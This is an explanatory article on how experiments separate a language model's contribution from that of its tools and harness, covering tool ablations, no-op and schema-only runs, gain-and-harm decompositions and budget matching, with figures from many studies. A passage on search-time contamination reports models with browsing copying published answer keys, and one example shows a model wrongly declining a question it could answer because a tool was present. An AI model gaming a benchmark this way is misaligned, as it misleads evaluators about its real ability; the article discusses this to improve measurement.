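# How experiments separate a model's contribution from its tools' contribution

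## The question and the four basic runs

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. Developers now commonly connect such models to other programs, such as a calculator, a search engine or an interpreter that runs computer code. They then test the combination on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score measures the combination's performance but does not show how much of the work the model did. That matters to anyone who wants to know whether models are getting better, or whether a cheaper model with the same programs would do as well.

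A comparison from February 2025 shows why a model's contribution is hard to separate from its tools' contribution. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced a system that searches the web and writes reports, and gave its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of over 3,000 expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects. Deep research scored 26.6%, while OpenAI's earlier model o1 scored 9.1% in the same table. The gap of 17.5 points could come from the tools, since only the deep research entry carries the note "with browsing + python tools", or from the model, since deep research ran on a version of the newer, then unreleased o3.

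Later figures allow a partial breakdown of the gain. When o3 came out that April, the technology news site Beebom reported that it scored 20.32% on the exam without tools and 24.9% with them. Moving from o1 to o3 without tools therefore accounts for about 11 points, and giving o3 its tools accounts for between 4 and 5. The remaining 1.7 points separate the ordinary o3 from the version inside deep research. This breakdown is rough because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), which puts o3 without tools at 20.2%, notes that earlier figures came from a former version of the exam. OpenAI's table also omits o1's score with the same tools. If that score had been 20%, it would be equally valid to attribute about 11 points to the tools and fewer than 7 to the newer model.

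### Model, tool and harness

The model is the trained network, which *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes as a learned function from a context (text, images or video) to an output. A tool is a separate program that the model can call and whose output it reads. To use a search engine, for example, the model writes a query in an agreed format. Other software recognises the query, runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input.

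That other software is part of the harness, meaning everything around the model: prompts, tools, context management, and stopping rules. Many sources call it a scaffold. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) observes that the field has no single definition, and that some authors use "scaffold" for what developers assemble before a run and "harness" for the code that executes it. In practice the two overlap, since the harness keeps rebuilding the prompt and the list of tools while the model works. The broad definition is the useful one for attribution because any of these parts can change a score.

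A harness includes more than tools. *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides it into three procedures: one selects what the model sees, one carries out the model's actions and updates the state of the task, and one ends the run. A tool appears in the first as a description in the text the model sees, and in the second as a program that the procedure runs. Much of the rest of the harness (the history of earlier steps, retries after a malformed answer, the time limit) would be there without any tools. These other parts can affect scores a great deal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), one model scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with another that preserved its reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations. Coding agents differ in many such ways at once. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of their source code, counts no tools in the agent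 Aider and 35 in SWE-agent, but it also finds that agents differ in how they handle context and in whether the user, the harness or the model controls the loop. A difference between two such agents' scores therefore does not measure the effect of the tools alone.

A capability gap is the difference in score between two systems on the same tasks. The systems may be two models, two combinations of model and tools, or a machine and a person. A gap between systems is a gap between models only when everything else is equal. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) therefore says that researchers who want to compare models should fix the scaffold or match it across them, because otherwise they are comparing whole agent systems.

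### Two models, one tool

The smallest experiment that can separate a model's contribution from a tool's has two models, one tool and four runs. The scores below are invented, and the effects are in percentage points.

| | Without the tool | With the tool | Tool effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20% | 50% | +30 |
| Strong model | 60% | 70% | +10 |
| Model effect | +40 | +20 | Interaction: −20 |

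The tool effect is the change in score when one model gains access to the tool, with the tasks unchanged. It is 30 points for the weak model and 10 for the strong one. The model effect is the change when one model replaces another, with the tools unchanged: 40 points without the tool and 20 with it. The interaction is the amount by which the tool effect differs from one model to another:

(70 − 60) − (50 − 20) = 10 − 30 = −20.

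Subtracting the two model effects gives the same figure, 20 − 40 = −20. A negative interaction means that the tool and the stronger model partly substitute for each other. For example, a calculator adds little to a model that can already do arithmetic. The interaction can also be positive, because a code interpreter adds little to a model that cannot write working code, and a better model may be the first to benefit from it.

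Now suppose that a developer publishes only the first and last cells, 20% for the old model alone and 70% for the new model with the tool. Those two scores don't determine how much of the 50-point gap is due to the model and how much to the tool. The whole gap would be due to the model if the old model had stayed at 20% with the tool and the new one had reached 70% without it. It would all be due to the tool if the old model had reached 70% with the tool and the new one had scored 20% without it. The two missing runs rule out most of these possibilities, but the split still depends on which change is made first. In this example, adding the tool first credits 30 points to the tool and 20 to the model, while changing the model first credits 40 to the model and 10 to the tool. Dividing the interaction between them therefore requires a convention about order, such as the average over both orders,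 which game theorists call the Shapley value.

Published scores sometimes cover all four runs. OpenAI (2025), in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, reported that with a Python interpreter o3 solved 98.4% of the problems on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, and the smaller o4-mini solved 99.5%. Without tools, they scored 88.9% and 92.7%, according to figures OpenAI listed that August. The interpreter therefore raised o3's score by 9.5 points and o4-mini's by 6.8, reducing o4-mini's lead from 3.8 points to 1.1. This interaction of −2.7 points may reflect only the limit of the scale, because o4-mini had just 7.3 points left to gain and could not have matched o3's 9.5-point gain with any tool.

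OpenAI added that the results with Python "should not be compared to the performance of models without tool access", and repeated the warning in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). The warning is sound for ranking models, but comparing a single model's results with and without Python measures the tool effect. Published rankings seldom allow the full calculation. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) points out that many leaderboards fix either the scaffold or the model, which gives only a single row or column of the table and leaves the interaction unmeasured.

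### Changing one thing at a time

Each effect in the table is a counterfactual comparison between what happened and what would have happened if only one thing had been different. Nobody can run the same attempt both with and without a tool, so experimenters run both versions on the same tasks and compare averages. A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so they need repeated runs to be precise about any one task. Zhang (2026) writes the expected result on task *x* under configuration *a* as μ<sub>*a*</sub>(*x*) in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers evaluate tools and reusable instructions. The effect of configuration *a* relative to *a′* is then the average of μ<sub>*a*</sub>(*x*) − μ<sub>*a′*</sub>(*x*) over all the tasks. If *a* and *a′* differ in both model and tool, this average measures the effect of changing both and can't be attributed to either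 one alone.

Experimenters can measure what a tool adds by deciding which runs have access to it and counting every task, whether or not the model calls the tool. This avoids the bias that arises from comparing attempts in which the model called the tool with those in which it did not. The model chose when to call the tool, and may have done so on the harder tasks. Pairing each attempt with a run of the same task without the tool removes the difference in difficulty, but Zhang shows that a bias can remain. Suppose all tasks are identical and the tool is useless, so that every attempt has a 50% chance of success. If the model happens to call the tool in exactly those attempts that succeed, they have a success rate of 100%, while their independent partners without the tool have 50%. The useless tool then appears to add 50 points.

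Even then, removing a tool rarely changes only one thing. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the prompt as the task, the system's instructions, the catalogue of tools and the record of earlier steps. Removing a tool also removes its catalogue entry and its results from the prompt. A process of many turns may shrink to a single answer, and the model reads and writes far fewer tokens, the short pieces of text in which developers measure computation. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of notes on a system card from the developer Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% on the exam of that name without tools and 64.7% with them. But the run with tools also included a procedure that compacted the context every 50,000 tokens, up to a total of 3 million. The 7.9-point difference therefore reflects the combined effect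 of web search, code execution and a much longer working process.

Zhang argues that this does not make the comparison invalid. If the question is whether to deploy the tool along with its overhead, the extra computation is part of what is deployed and one of the ways it helps. Whether the tool is the best use of a fixed budget is a separate question, for which the review cites a study of web agents by Hajimiri and colleagues. When they gave the plain agent 15 steps instead of 10 and a trimmed description of each web page, the gains from adding further modules often vanished. The budgets matched only approximately, but the result is reason enough to ask for token counts alongside any tool effect.

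Changing the prompt can't undo the effects of training a model with tools. OpenAI trained deep research on tasks that required a browser and Python. Running it without them would show how well that model works without the tools it trained with, but a similar model trained without tools may do better. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) raises the same problem for experiments that swap tools, noting that an agent given a baseline tool in place of the adapted one may behave differently than if it had trained with the baseline.

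### Three questions that get confused

"How much does the tool matter?" can mean at least three things, and they call for different experiments.

The question may be what access to the tool adds for this model. The tool effect is the answer, and it is a net figure. If it is ten points for the strong model, the tool could have helped the model solve ten more tasks in a hundred, or helped it solve fifteen more and made it fail five it would otherwise have solved. The tool effect also counts every gain, however the model got the answer. OpenAI found that a model with browsing sometimes came across the exact answers to test questions online, so it blocked some websites and marked suspicious attempts as wrong. Without such measures, an answer copied from a leaked key would raise the tool effect as much as one found through real research.

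It may instead mean how far the answer depends on what the tool returns. Access to a tool can help even when the answer doesn't depend on the tool's content. Zhang imagines a case in which listing the descriptions of some reusable instructions improves every task, though the instructions themselves are useless. An answer can also depend on what the tool returns when access doesn't help. For example, a model may be able to name a country's capital without searching, but look it up anyway and copy whatever the page says. Removing the search engine would do no harm, but a false page would make the answer wrong. So a tool effect near zero doesn't prove that the model's answers don't depend on what the tool returns.

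Finally, the question may be how much of the difference between two systems comes from the model and how much from the tool. Answering it requires both models, and the answer holds only for those models, that tool and those tasks. A split between model and harness is also easy to mistake for a split between model and tool. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, paired three models with two scaffolds in eight scientific domains and concluded that the model largely determined performance. Their environments used standardized tool interfaces, so the finding concerns how the scaffold prompts the model and handles its calls, and does not measure what the tools added. In other cases, the information needed for any split is missing. According to its abstract, *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* audited public claims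 that AI systems had solved open mathematical problems and found that the reports lacked details needed to distinguish the model's contribution from support in its environment, such as proof-checking software.

### The families of designs

In tool removal, a form of ablation, researchers measure the tool effect directly by running the same model on the same tasks with and without the tool. To separate the effect of the tool's output from the effect of its presence, they can use a no-op tool, which the model can call as usual but which returns nothing useful, or a schema-only run, in which the model sees the tool's description but cannot execute it. A degraded tool returns wrong, random or noisy output, and the drop in performance shows how much the model relies on that output. An oracle tool always returns the correct output, so any remaining errors must come from something else.

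Researchers can also hold the tools fixed and change the model, which measures the model's effect, or keep the model and change the rest of the harness. Testing several models under each of several tool conditions shows the interaction, which is how much the tools' effect depends on the model. A tool-alone baseline runs the tool without a language model, using a fixed rule, a random policy or a simple program, to measure how much of the score needs no language model. A human baseline records people's scores on the same tasks under stated conditions of tools, time and expertise. Comparing people with a model that has a search engine means little unless the people have one too.

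## Running the same model with and without the tool

Running one model on the same tasks with and without the tool fills one row of the four-run table, and the difference between the two scores is the tool effect. The experimenter scores both runs by the same rule and doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. In one run, the prompt describes the tool and the harness executes any call the model makes, while in the other, the prompt leaves the tool out and the model has to answer unaided. *Toolformer* (Schick et al., 2023) made an early version of this comparison. It took a model trained to write tool calls and tested it both normally and with the calls disabled.

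Because both runs use the same tasks, the experimenter can compare them task by task. This gives a more precise estimate of the difference, since a hard task is usually hard in both runs. It also shows which answers changed, a detail that published results often omit.

### Answers gained and answers lost

The tool effect is a net figure, so it does not show how many answers changed. Claude Mythos Preview gained 7.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. It would have gained the same amount if 7.9% of all questions had changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, or if all 43.2% that it failed without tools had become right and 35.3% had become wrong. The first case is probably much closer to what happened, but checking this requires the results for each question.

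Even ordinary tools can lower a model's accuracy. *ToolLibGen* (2025), a study of automatically written tool libraries, compares three models on graduate-level questions in science, mathematics and medicine. Each model answered once by reasoning in words and once with a Python interpreter as its only tool. With the interpreter, average accuracy fell from 57.1% to 52.2% for GPT-4.1, from 54.0% to 51.6% for GPT-oss-20B and from 52.8% to 49.3% for Qwen3-8B. By contrast, OpenAI's o3 gained 9.5 points from a Python interpreter on competition mathematics. Whether a tool helps or hurts therefore depends on the model and the tasks. Even when a tool lowers average accuracy, it may help on many individual questions.

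### The four-term decomposition

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, split the tool effect into two kinds of gain and two kinds of harm. Their derivation begins by dividing the tasks into those the model solves without the tool, *S*, and those it fails without the tool, *F*. The score without the tool is then P(*S*), the share of tasks in *S*. With the tool available, the model gets some tasks in each group right (✓) and some wrong (✗), so the tool effect *G* is

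*G* = P(*F*) · P(✓ | *F*) + P(*S*) · P(✓ | *S*) − P(*S*).

Since P(✓ | *S*) = 1 − P(✗ | *S*), the last two terms combine:

*G* = P(*F*) · P(✓ | *F*) − P(*S*) · P(✗ | *S*).

In words, the tool effect is the share of tasks rescued minus the share spoiled. The model calls the tool on some tasks (*c*) and not on others (¬*c*), so each half divides again:

- Call gain: P(*F*) · P(*c* | *F*) · P(✓ | *c*, *F*)
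- Schema gain: P(*F*) · P(¬*c* | *F*) · P(✓ | ¬*c*, *F*)
- Call harm: P(*S*) · P(*c* | *S*) · P(✗ | *c*, *S*)
- Schema harm: P(*S*) · P(¬*c* | *S*) · P(✗ | ¬*c*, *S*)

The tool effect is the sum of the two gains minus the sum of the two harms. The tool's description in the prompt is usually called its "schema". The schema terms count answers that changed even though the model never called the tool.

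Suppose that a model solves 60 of 100 tasks unaided and 68 with a tool. These invented figures might break down as follows.

| | Calls the tool | Does not call it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks failed without the tool | 25 tasks, 12 now right: call gain +12 | 15 tasks, 3 now right: schema gain +3 |
| 60 tasks solved without the tool | 20 tasks, 5 now wrong: call harm −5 | 40 tasks, 2 now wrong: schema harm −2 |

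The tool effect is 12 + 3 − 5 − 2 = 8 points, but 22 answers changed. Judging by the table, stopping the model from calling the existing tool on tasks it can already solve could raise the score by up to 5 points. A developer who saw only the 8-point effect might look for a better tool instead.

Each term is the product of what Ma and colleagues call mass (the size of the group), policy (how often the model calls the tool, or doesn't, within the group) and quality (how often the answer then changes). In the example, call gain is 0.40 × 25/40 × 12/25 = 0.12. The factors matter when a model changes over time. If it learns to solve more tasks unaided, *F* shrinks and call gain can fall even though the model uses the tool as well as before.

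The decomposition is an accounting identity, so it holds for any two runs, whether or not the tool caused the changes. The model chooses when to call the tool, so call gain does not isolate the effect of calling it. Ma and colleagues likewise do not treat schema gain as a pure causal effect of the description.

Chance also inflates the gross gains and harms, but not the net effect. If a model has a 50% chance of success on every task and the tool is useless, two independent runs will differ on about half of the tasks. About a quarter will look like gains and a quarter like harms, for a net effect of about zero. *ToolLibGen* gives an idea of how large this inflation can be. For two of its test sets, it kept only questions that a model had failed when reasoning without tools. On another attempt without tools, GPT-4.1 solved 55.8% of these questions in the science set and 66.7% in the medical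 set. Part of that could be a difference between models, if a weaker one made the first attempt. But *ToolLibGen* points to luck, because the questions are multiple-choice and a model wavering between two options may pick the other one next time. An experiment that supplied a tool for the second attempt and counted every recovered question as a gain would have credited the tool with many recoveries that happen without it.

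A second run without the tool guards against this mistake by showing how many answers change when the setup stays the same. Ma and colleagues instead reduced the randomness by having their models always choose the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so repeated runs should nearly agree. A change in the prompt can still turn a borderline answer from right to wrong or wrong to right, and that effect would appear among the schema terms.

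### Answers lost to an unneeded tool

Schema harm can be very large. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, tested it with questions that the tool could not help answer. They wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten domains, each with its own tool. In the weather domain, for example, the tool looks up current conditions. One question in each pair needs the tool ("What is the current weather in Paris?"), and the other is a general-knowledge question on the same subject ("Which atmospheric layer contains most weather?"). Six models answered the general-knowledge questions first without the tool and then with it available. The prompt did not tell them whether to use it.

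Without the tool, the models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly, so they had the knowledge they needed for nearly all of them. With the tool available, they answered only 63.5% correctly. Of the 2,945 answers that were correct without the tool, 1,056 became wrong with it. Based on the totals, only 16 of the 55 wrong answers became right.

| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with it available | Called the tool |
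|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |

Flash-Lite lost 380 correct answers but called the tool in only 39 of its 500 attempts. At least 341 of the losses, about nine in ten, happened without a call and must be schema harm. In one case, the model correctly named the anemometer without a tool, but with the weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Llama called its tool on three questions in four, so needless calls probably explain more of its losses.

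A conversation's history can also change many answers while barely changing the total score. Paturi and colleagues repeated the test after an exchange in which the model had used the tool successfully. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by only 2.4 points, or 12 answers in 500. Among the questions it had answered correctly without the tool, however, 74 answers changed from wrong to right between the two tests with the tool, and 86 changed from right to wrong.

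The experimenters then added a short instruction to the prompt, explaining that the tool was optional and did not limit what the model could answer. This raised Llama's score by 45.6 points and Flash-Lite's by 41.0. But it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the questions that did need the tool, from 95.4% to 86.8%. So the measured effect of a tool can change greatly with the wording of the prompt, even when the model and the tool stay the same.

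The study ran each question once per condition and gives no confidence intervals. It also used a Gemini model to mark the answers, including those of the three Gemini models. Neither weakness could easily produce a 35-point fall. The larger limit is that the result may not generalize, because the models are from 2024 and 2025, each had one narrow tool, and two of the six lost almost nothing. A newer model with a general search engine may not be harmed, but researchers can establish that only by also running it without the tool.

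### A zoom tool over the course of training

Ma and colleagues devised their decomposition to find out what models learn when they train with a tool. They studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and a crop-and-zoom tool. The model gives the coordinates of a rectangle and receives that part of the image enlarged. Qwen3-VL-8B had already been trained with this tool, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B had not. Both then underwent reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The models trained on about 15,000 questions about images, and the reward depended only on the final answer. Ma and colleagues tested each model with and without the tool at 21 checkpoints, or saved stages of training, on six benchmarks with questions about fine visual detail.

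Averaged over the benchmarks, the scores at the two ends of training were as follows, with differences computed before rounding.

| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, without the tool | 48.4% | 63.4% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, with the tool | 41.9% | 65.4% | +23.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, tool effect | −6.4 | +2.0 | +8.4 |
| Qwen3-VL, without the tool | 53.0% | 69.3% | +16.3 |
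| Qwen3-VL, with the tool | 61.2% | 74.2% | +13.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, tool effect | +8.2 | +4.9 | −3.3 |

For each model, the improvement with the tool equals the improvement without it plus the change in the tool effect. Qwen2.5-VL gained 23.4 points with the tool, but it also gained 15.0 points when it could not zoom. Most of the remaining gain came from the tool no longer lowering its score, as it had at the start. Someone who tested only with the tool might instead conclude that the model had learned to zoom. Qwen3-VL improved more without the tool than with it, so it ended up depending on the tool less.

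Ma and colleagues summarized the whole course of training with one number, the tool contribution ratio. They added up the absolute values of the change in the tool effect across checkpoints, did the same for the change in performance without the tool, and divided the first total by the sum of the two. The ratio was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL (95% interval roughly 0.20 to 0.41) and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL (roughly 0.10 to 0.31), so the change in performance without the tool was the larger component for both models.

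The ratio measures the size of the change in the tool's effect, but not whether the effect grew or shrank. Qwen3-VL's tool effect shrank during training, which reduced the improvement, so its ratio of 22% does not mean that 22% of the improvement came from the tool. The ratio also does not measure how useful the tool is. A tool that added 20 points at every checkpoint would have a ratio of zero, because its effect never changed.

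Of the four terms, those for harm fell steadily in both models, mainly schema harm in Qwen2.5-VL and call harm in Qwen3-VL. When Qwen2.5-VL called the tool on a task it could solve unaided, it got the answer wrong 39.8% of the time before training and 4.4% after. For Qwen3-VL, the rate fell from 15.7% to 6.8%. Success rates changed much less when the models called the tool on tasks they failed unaided. They went from 9.7% to 13.2% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 41.1% to 36.6% for Qwen3-VL. In both models the intervals before and after training overlap, so these success rates may not have changed at all.

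The tasks that the models failed unaided at the end of training were fewer and harder than those at the start, because the models had learned to solve the easier ones. The rate of successful rescues rose substantially across all the tasks that each model had failed at the start, but very little on those it still could not solve unaided. The models may therefore have become better at using the tool mostly on tasks for which they no longer needed it.

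The experimenters also inspected failures by hand. Qwen2.5-VL failed 370 tasks in three of the benchmarks without the tool, both before and after training, and still failed them with it. It had not called the tool on 271 of these, and in a sample of 100 of those, the reviewers judged that it should have in 82. Of the 99 failures in which it did call the tool, 52 involved a crop of the wrong region, and in another 37 the crop held the necessary evidence but the model still answered wrongly. Most of these failures therefore came from how the model used the tool, and a better zoom tool would not help when the model doesn't call it or looks in the wrong place.

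### Removing the tool during training

A model trained with a tool may work better or worse without it than a model that never had the tool. To find out which, experimenters have to train a second model without the tool.

Ma and colleagues trained such models with the same procedure but no tool, and tested them without it. Qwen2.5-VL reached 64.4%, against 63.6% for the version trained with the tool. Qwen3-VL reached 67.8%, against 68.1%. Across all checkpoints, the two versions differed by less than two points on average. Training with the zoom tool therefore made little difference to how well these models performed without it, so running the tool-trained versions without the tool gave a fair baseline.

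Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, got a somewhat different result. They started from Mini-o3, a version of Qwen2.5-VL already trained to zoom, and trained it further on 1,200 questions about the positions of objects in three-dimensional space. They tested it on a benchmark of 5,250 such questions, averaging over eight answers to each. In the conditions that banned tool use, the model had no tool during the further training or the test.

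| Training condition | Attempts using the tool, start to end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tool available | 20% to 2% | 59.2% |
| Tool banned | 0% throughout | 58.1% |
| Bonus for using the tool | 20% to 100% | 59.9% |
| Tool available, varied attempts encouraged | 20% to 3% | 62.9% |
| Tool banned, varied attempts encouraged | 0% throughout | 57.8% |

With the tool available, the model largely stopped using it as its accuracy rose. Taking the tool away at the end would remove something that it used in about one attempt in fifty, so a test-time comparison would probably show a small tool effect. Yet the model that never had the tool finished 1.1 points lower. Kim and colleagues conclude that the tool served as scaffolding, meaning a support that helps the model learn and that it can later do without. (This has nothing to do with "scaffold" as a name for the harness.)

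A gap of 1.1 points is weak evidence for this, because the comparison gives only one accuracy for each condition, and two training runs could easily differ by a point by chance. Ma and colleagues found a gap of similar size in the opposite direction for Qwen2.5-VL and treated the two versions as nearly equal. The last two rows of the table are stronger evidence. In those runs, the training objective included a term that rewards varied attempts, and the model with the tool finished 5.1 points ahead of the one without it. The variety helped only when the model could also look at different parts of the image.

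The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Mini-o3 had already learned to zoom, so banning the tool also blocked a learned behavior, whereas Qwen2.5-VL had never trained with the tool. Ma and colleagues also tested mostly fine detail, while Kim and colleagues tested spatial relations. On present evidence, training with a tool sometimes improves a model's ability without it and sometimes barely does. In either case, the tool's effect could be near zero at the end of training.

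### Removing one tool from several

To find out which of a system's tools matter, developers can start with no tools and add them one at a time, or start with the full set and leave out one tool at a time. The two procedures can rank the same tools differently. Suppose two search engines find the same pages, and either one alone raises the score by 20 points. If developers add them in sequence, the first appears to contribute 20 points and the second none. If they leave out one at a time, neither appears to matter, because the remaining engine finds the same pages.

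*TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek V3.2 with all its tools and with one removed. The model played a puzzle called Bridges, in which the player connects numbered islands on a grid so that each has the right number of bridges. The tools could make a move, draw the current board, list how many bridges each island still needed, list the legal moves, and report which islands were connected. None of them solved the puzzle or suggested a move. The model attempted 50 hard puzzles under each condition.

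| Tools available | Puzzles solved | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 25,640 |
| Make a move, draw the board | 26% | 28,308 |
| + bridges still needed | 42% | 22,784 |
| + legal moves | 44% | 19,570 |
| + connected islands | 48% | 18,030 |
| + possible links between groups (full set) | 50% | 17,571 |
| Full set without drawing the board | 50% | 22,294 |
| Make a move, bridges still needed | 46% | 27,301 |

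The apparent value of drawing the board depends on which other tools the model has. It seems harmful in the first pair of tools, which lowers the score by 14 points, but leaving it out of the full set makes no difference, and leaving it out of the set of three raises the score by 4. The value of the list of bridges still needed also depends on the other tools. Adding it to the first pair raises the score by 16 points, but much of that gain only recovers the points lost with the first pair. Together with the tool for making moves, it adds 6 points to the score without tools. Maniparambil and colleagues never removed it from the full set, where the list of legal moves might partly replace it, so the experiment doesn't establish how the tools would rank if each were left out in turn.

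Most of these differences are also too small to establish with 50 puzzles. Each puzzle is worth two points, so the steps from 42% to 44% and from 48% to 50% are one puzzle each. The 95% interval runs from about 28% to 54% around a score of 40%, and from about 37% to 63% around 50%. Comparing the results puzzle by puzzle helps, but not enough to establish a rise from 40% to 50%, which is a net gain of five puzzles. Even if the model solved five new puzzles and still solved all the earlier ones, a split that lopsided would occur by chance once in 16 times. The largest step, from 26% to 42%, is a net gain of eight puzzles. Chance is an unlikely explanation if the model gained eight puzzles with the new tool and lost none (1 in 128), but a more plausible one if it gained twelve and lost four (about 1 in 13). The published totals don't show which happened.

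An experimenter would need many more puzzles to reliably detect a true gain of ten percentage points. If the model solves 20% of the puzzles only with the tool and 10% only without it, about 230 puzzles give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

In the same study, a one-sentence instruction to backtrack after a dead end lowered DeepSeek's score on the hard puzzles without tools from 40% to 28%. Writing the grid as comma-separated integers raised it from 40% to 74%, more than three times the 10-point gain from the full set of tools. This supports the experimenters' view that DeepSeek's main difficulty is reading the grid, and that the tools help by presenting the same facts in a more convenient form. The 10-point gain was also measured with only one way of writing the puzzle, and the same tools might add much less with the integer grid.

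### Unequal budgets

Using a tool often involves extra computation, which can account for part of the tool's effect, as Hajimiri and colleagues' work on web agents suggests. A budget-matched control gives the model the same amount of computation without the tool. The model can use it to reason for longer, or to make several attempts and pick an answer from them.

In the Bridges experiment, by contrast, the full set of tools gave the highest score with 31% fewer tokens than the run without tools, and the condition with the most tokens scored lowest. The model also had room to continue without tools, since it used on average about a quarter of the 100,000 tokens the benchmark allowed. Extra tokens therefore can't explain the higher score with the full set, though chance may have contributed.

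Matching the two conditions is harder when the tool supplies something other than text. Ma and colleagues limited responses to 8,192 tokens both with and without the zoom tool, but a model that zooms also receives additional images. A tool that returned a random crop of the same size would supply as much visual input without the useful detail, so it would be a better-matched control than any limit on text.

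Experimenters also have to choose whether to match tokens, cost or time. Two runs that use equal tokens can differ in cost and time, because reading a long search result is usually cheaper than writing as many tokens of reasoning, while a slow tool may take minutes and use few tokens. Matching at a single budget can also mislead if the tool helps at small budgets but longer reasoning catches up at large ones. Measuring both protocols at several budgets and comparing the two curves is more informative.

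### Tools that find the published answers

Comparing runs with and without a search tool can overstate how much the tool improves the model's answers. If a benchmark's questions and answers are online, the model can find and copy them, which is known as search-time contamination. It can do this only in the run with the tool, so all of the benefit is counted as part of the tool effect. In the more familiar kind of contamination, the answers were in the model's training data, so the model can recall them in both runs and the benefit mostly cancels out of the difference.

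*ToolLibGen* shows how much a tool's prior contact with the test can matter, although its tools are Python functions rather than a search engine. It builds its function library from questions and their worked solutions. On questions used to build the library, access to it raised GPT-4.1's average accuracy from 55.9% to 70.3%. On a separate benchmark, accuracy rose from 57.1% to 60.6%. The other two models gained about 15 points on the familiar questions and between 3 and 7 on the new ones. *ToolLibGen* reports the two settings separately and uses the first to test whether a model can find the right function. The question sets also differ in format and difficulty, so the gap does not measure leakage alone. But a reader who saw only the first setting would greatly overestimate how much the library helps with new problems.

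OpenAI's two remedies, blocking websites and marking suspicious attempts as wrong, each introduce a bias. Blocking a site also removes any legitimate information on it. Marking an attempt wrong penalises a model that would have reached the answer anyway, so it can make the tool's measured effect too low. Rerunning the question with the offending page blocked would avoid the second problem, and using unpublished questions avoids both.

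The four-term decomposition narrows the search for copied answers. If a model finds an answer with a tool that it couldn't have produced itself, the task counts as a call gain, so an auditor can start with those tasks and read what the tool returned. Ma and colleagues checked call gains from their zoom tool in a similar way, though they were looking for lucky guesses rather than leaks. Human reviewers and a Gemini model examined 269 call gains to judge whether the crop had helped. The reviewers and Gemini agreed that it had in 93.0% of Qwen3-VL's cases but only 63.4% of Qwen2.5-VL's.

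## Keeping the tool interface but removing its output

Removing a tool takes away both the information it would have returned and the work of using it. A model with a calculator has to read the calculator's description, decide when to call it, write the call in the right format and fit the result into its answer. Any of these steps can go wrong even when the calculator works perfectly. If removing the tool doesn't change performance, the tool could be useless, or the difficulty of using it could cancel out its benefit. The developer needs a different tool in the first case and a simpler way to call the same tool in the second.

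To separate the model's contribution from its tools' contribution, experimenters add schema-only runs or runs with a no-op tool. In these runs, the model has some or all of the tool interface but gets nothing useful from it.

### From plain reasoning to a working calculator

*Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses a series of four runs to add the parts of the interface one at a time. The main test uses GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, with a calculator as the only tool. Each model gave 2,500 answers per run: 500 problems in five versions, one clean and four padded with distracting sentences, such as similar facts about other people.

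In the plain run, the model has no tool and reasons step by step before answering. The format run also has no tool, but its prompt imposes the strict format of function calling, the convention by which models write tool calls as structured data. In the no-op run, the model can call the calculator, but a stub (a stand-in program) returns nothing useful. In the full run, the calculator works. If *A* is the accuracy in a run, the three differences are:

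- Format: *A*(format) − *A*(plain)
- Protocol: *A*(no-op) − *A*(format)
- Execution: *A*(full) − *A*(no-op)

The intermediate scores cancel when the three are added, so

*A*(full) − *A*(plain) = format + protocol + execution.

Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had these results.

| Run | Accuracy | Change from the run above |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 85.44% | |
| Function-calling format, no tool | 84.84% | −0.60 (format) |
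| No-op calculator | 30.64% | −54.20 (protocol) |
| Working calculator | 52.08% | +21.44 (execution) |
| Working calculator against plain reasoning | | −33.36 (net) |

The same calculator on the same problems appears to add 21 points or subtract 33, depending on the reference run. Both figures are correct. The +21 compares a working calculator with a broken one, for a model that has to go through the interface either way. The −33 compares having the calculator with reasoning without one, so it is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to give Qwen3-4B a calculator. A paper that reported only the no-op comparison could present the calculator as a large success when the model would do much better without it.

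HotpotQA is a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several passages. For these questions, the models had tools for searching and reading sentences, comparing values and calculating. The losses and gains for all three models follow, with differences computed before rounding.

| | Format | Protocol | Execution | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | −0.60 | −54.20 | +21.44 | −33.36 |
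| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | −12.84 | −27.64 | +24.84 | −15.64 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | −3.96 | −37.92 | +27.76 | −14.12 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | −3.87 | −14.23 | +15.63 | −2.47 |
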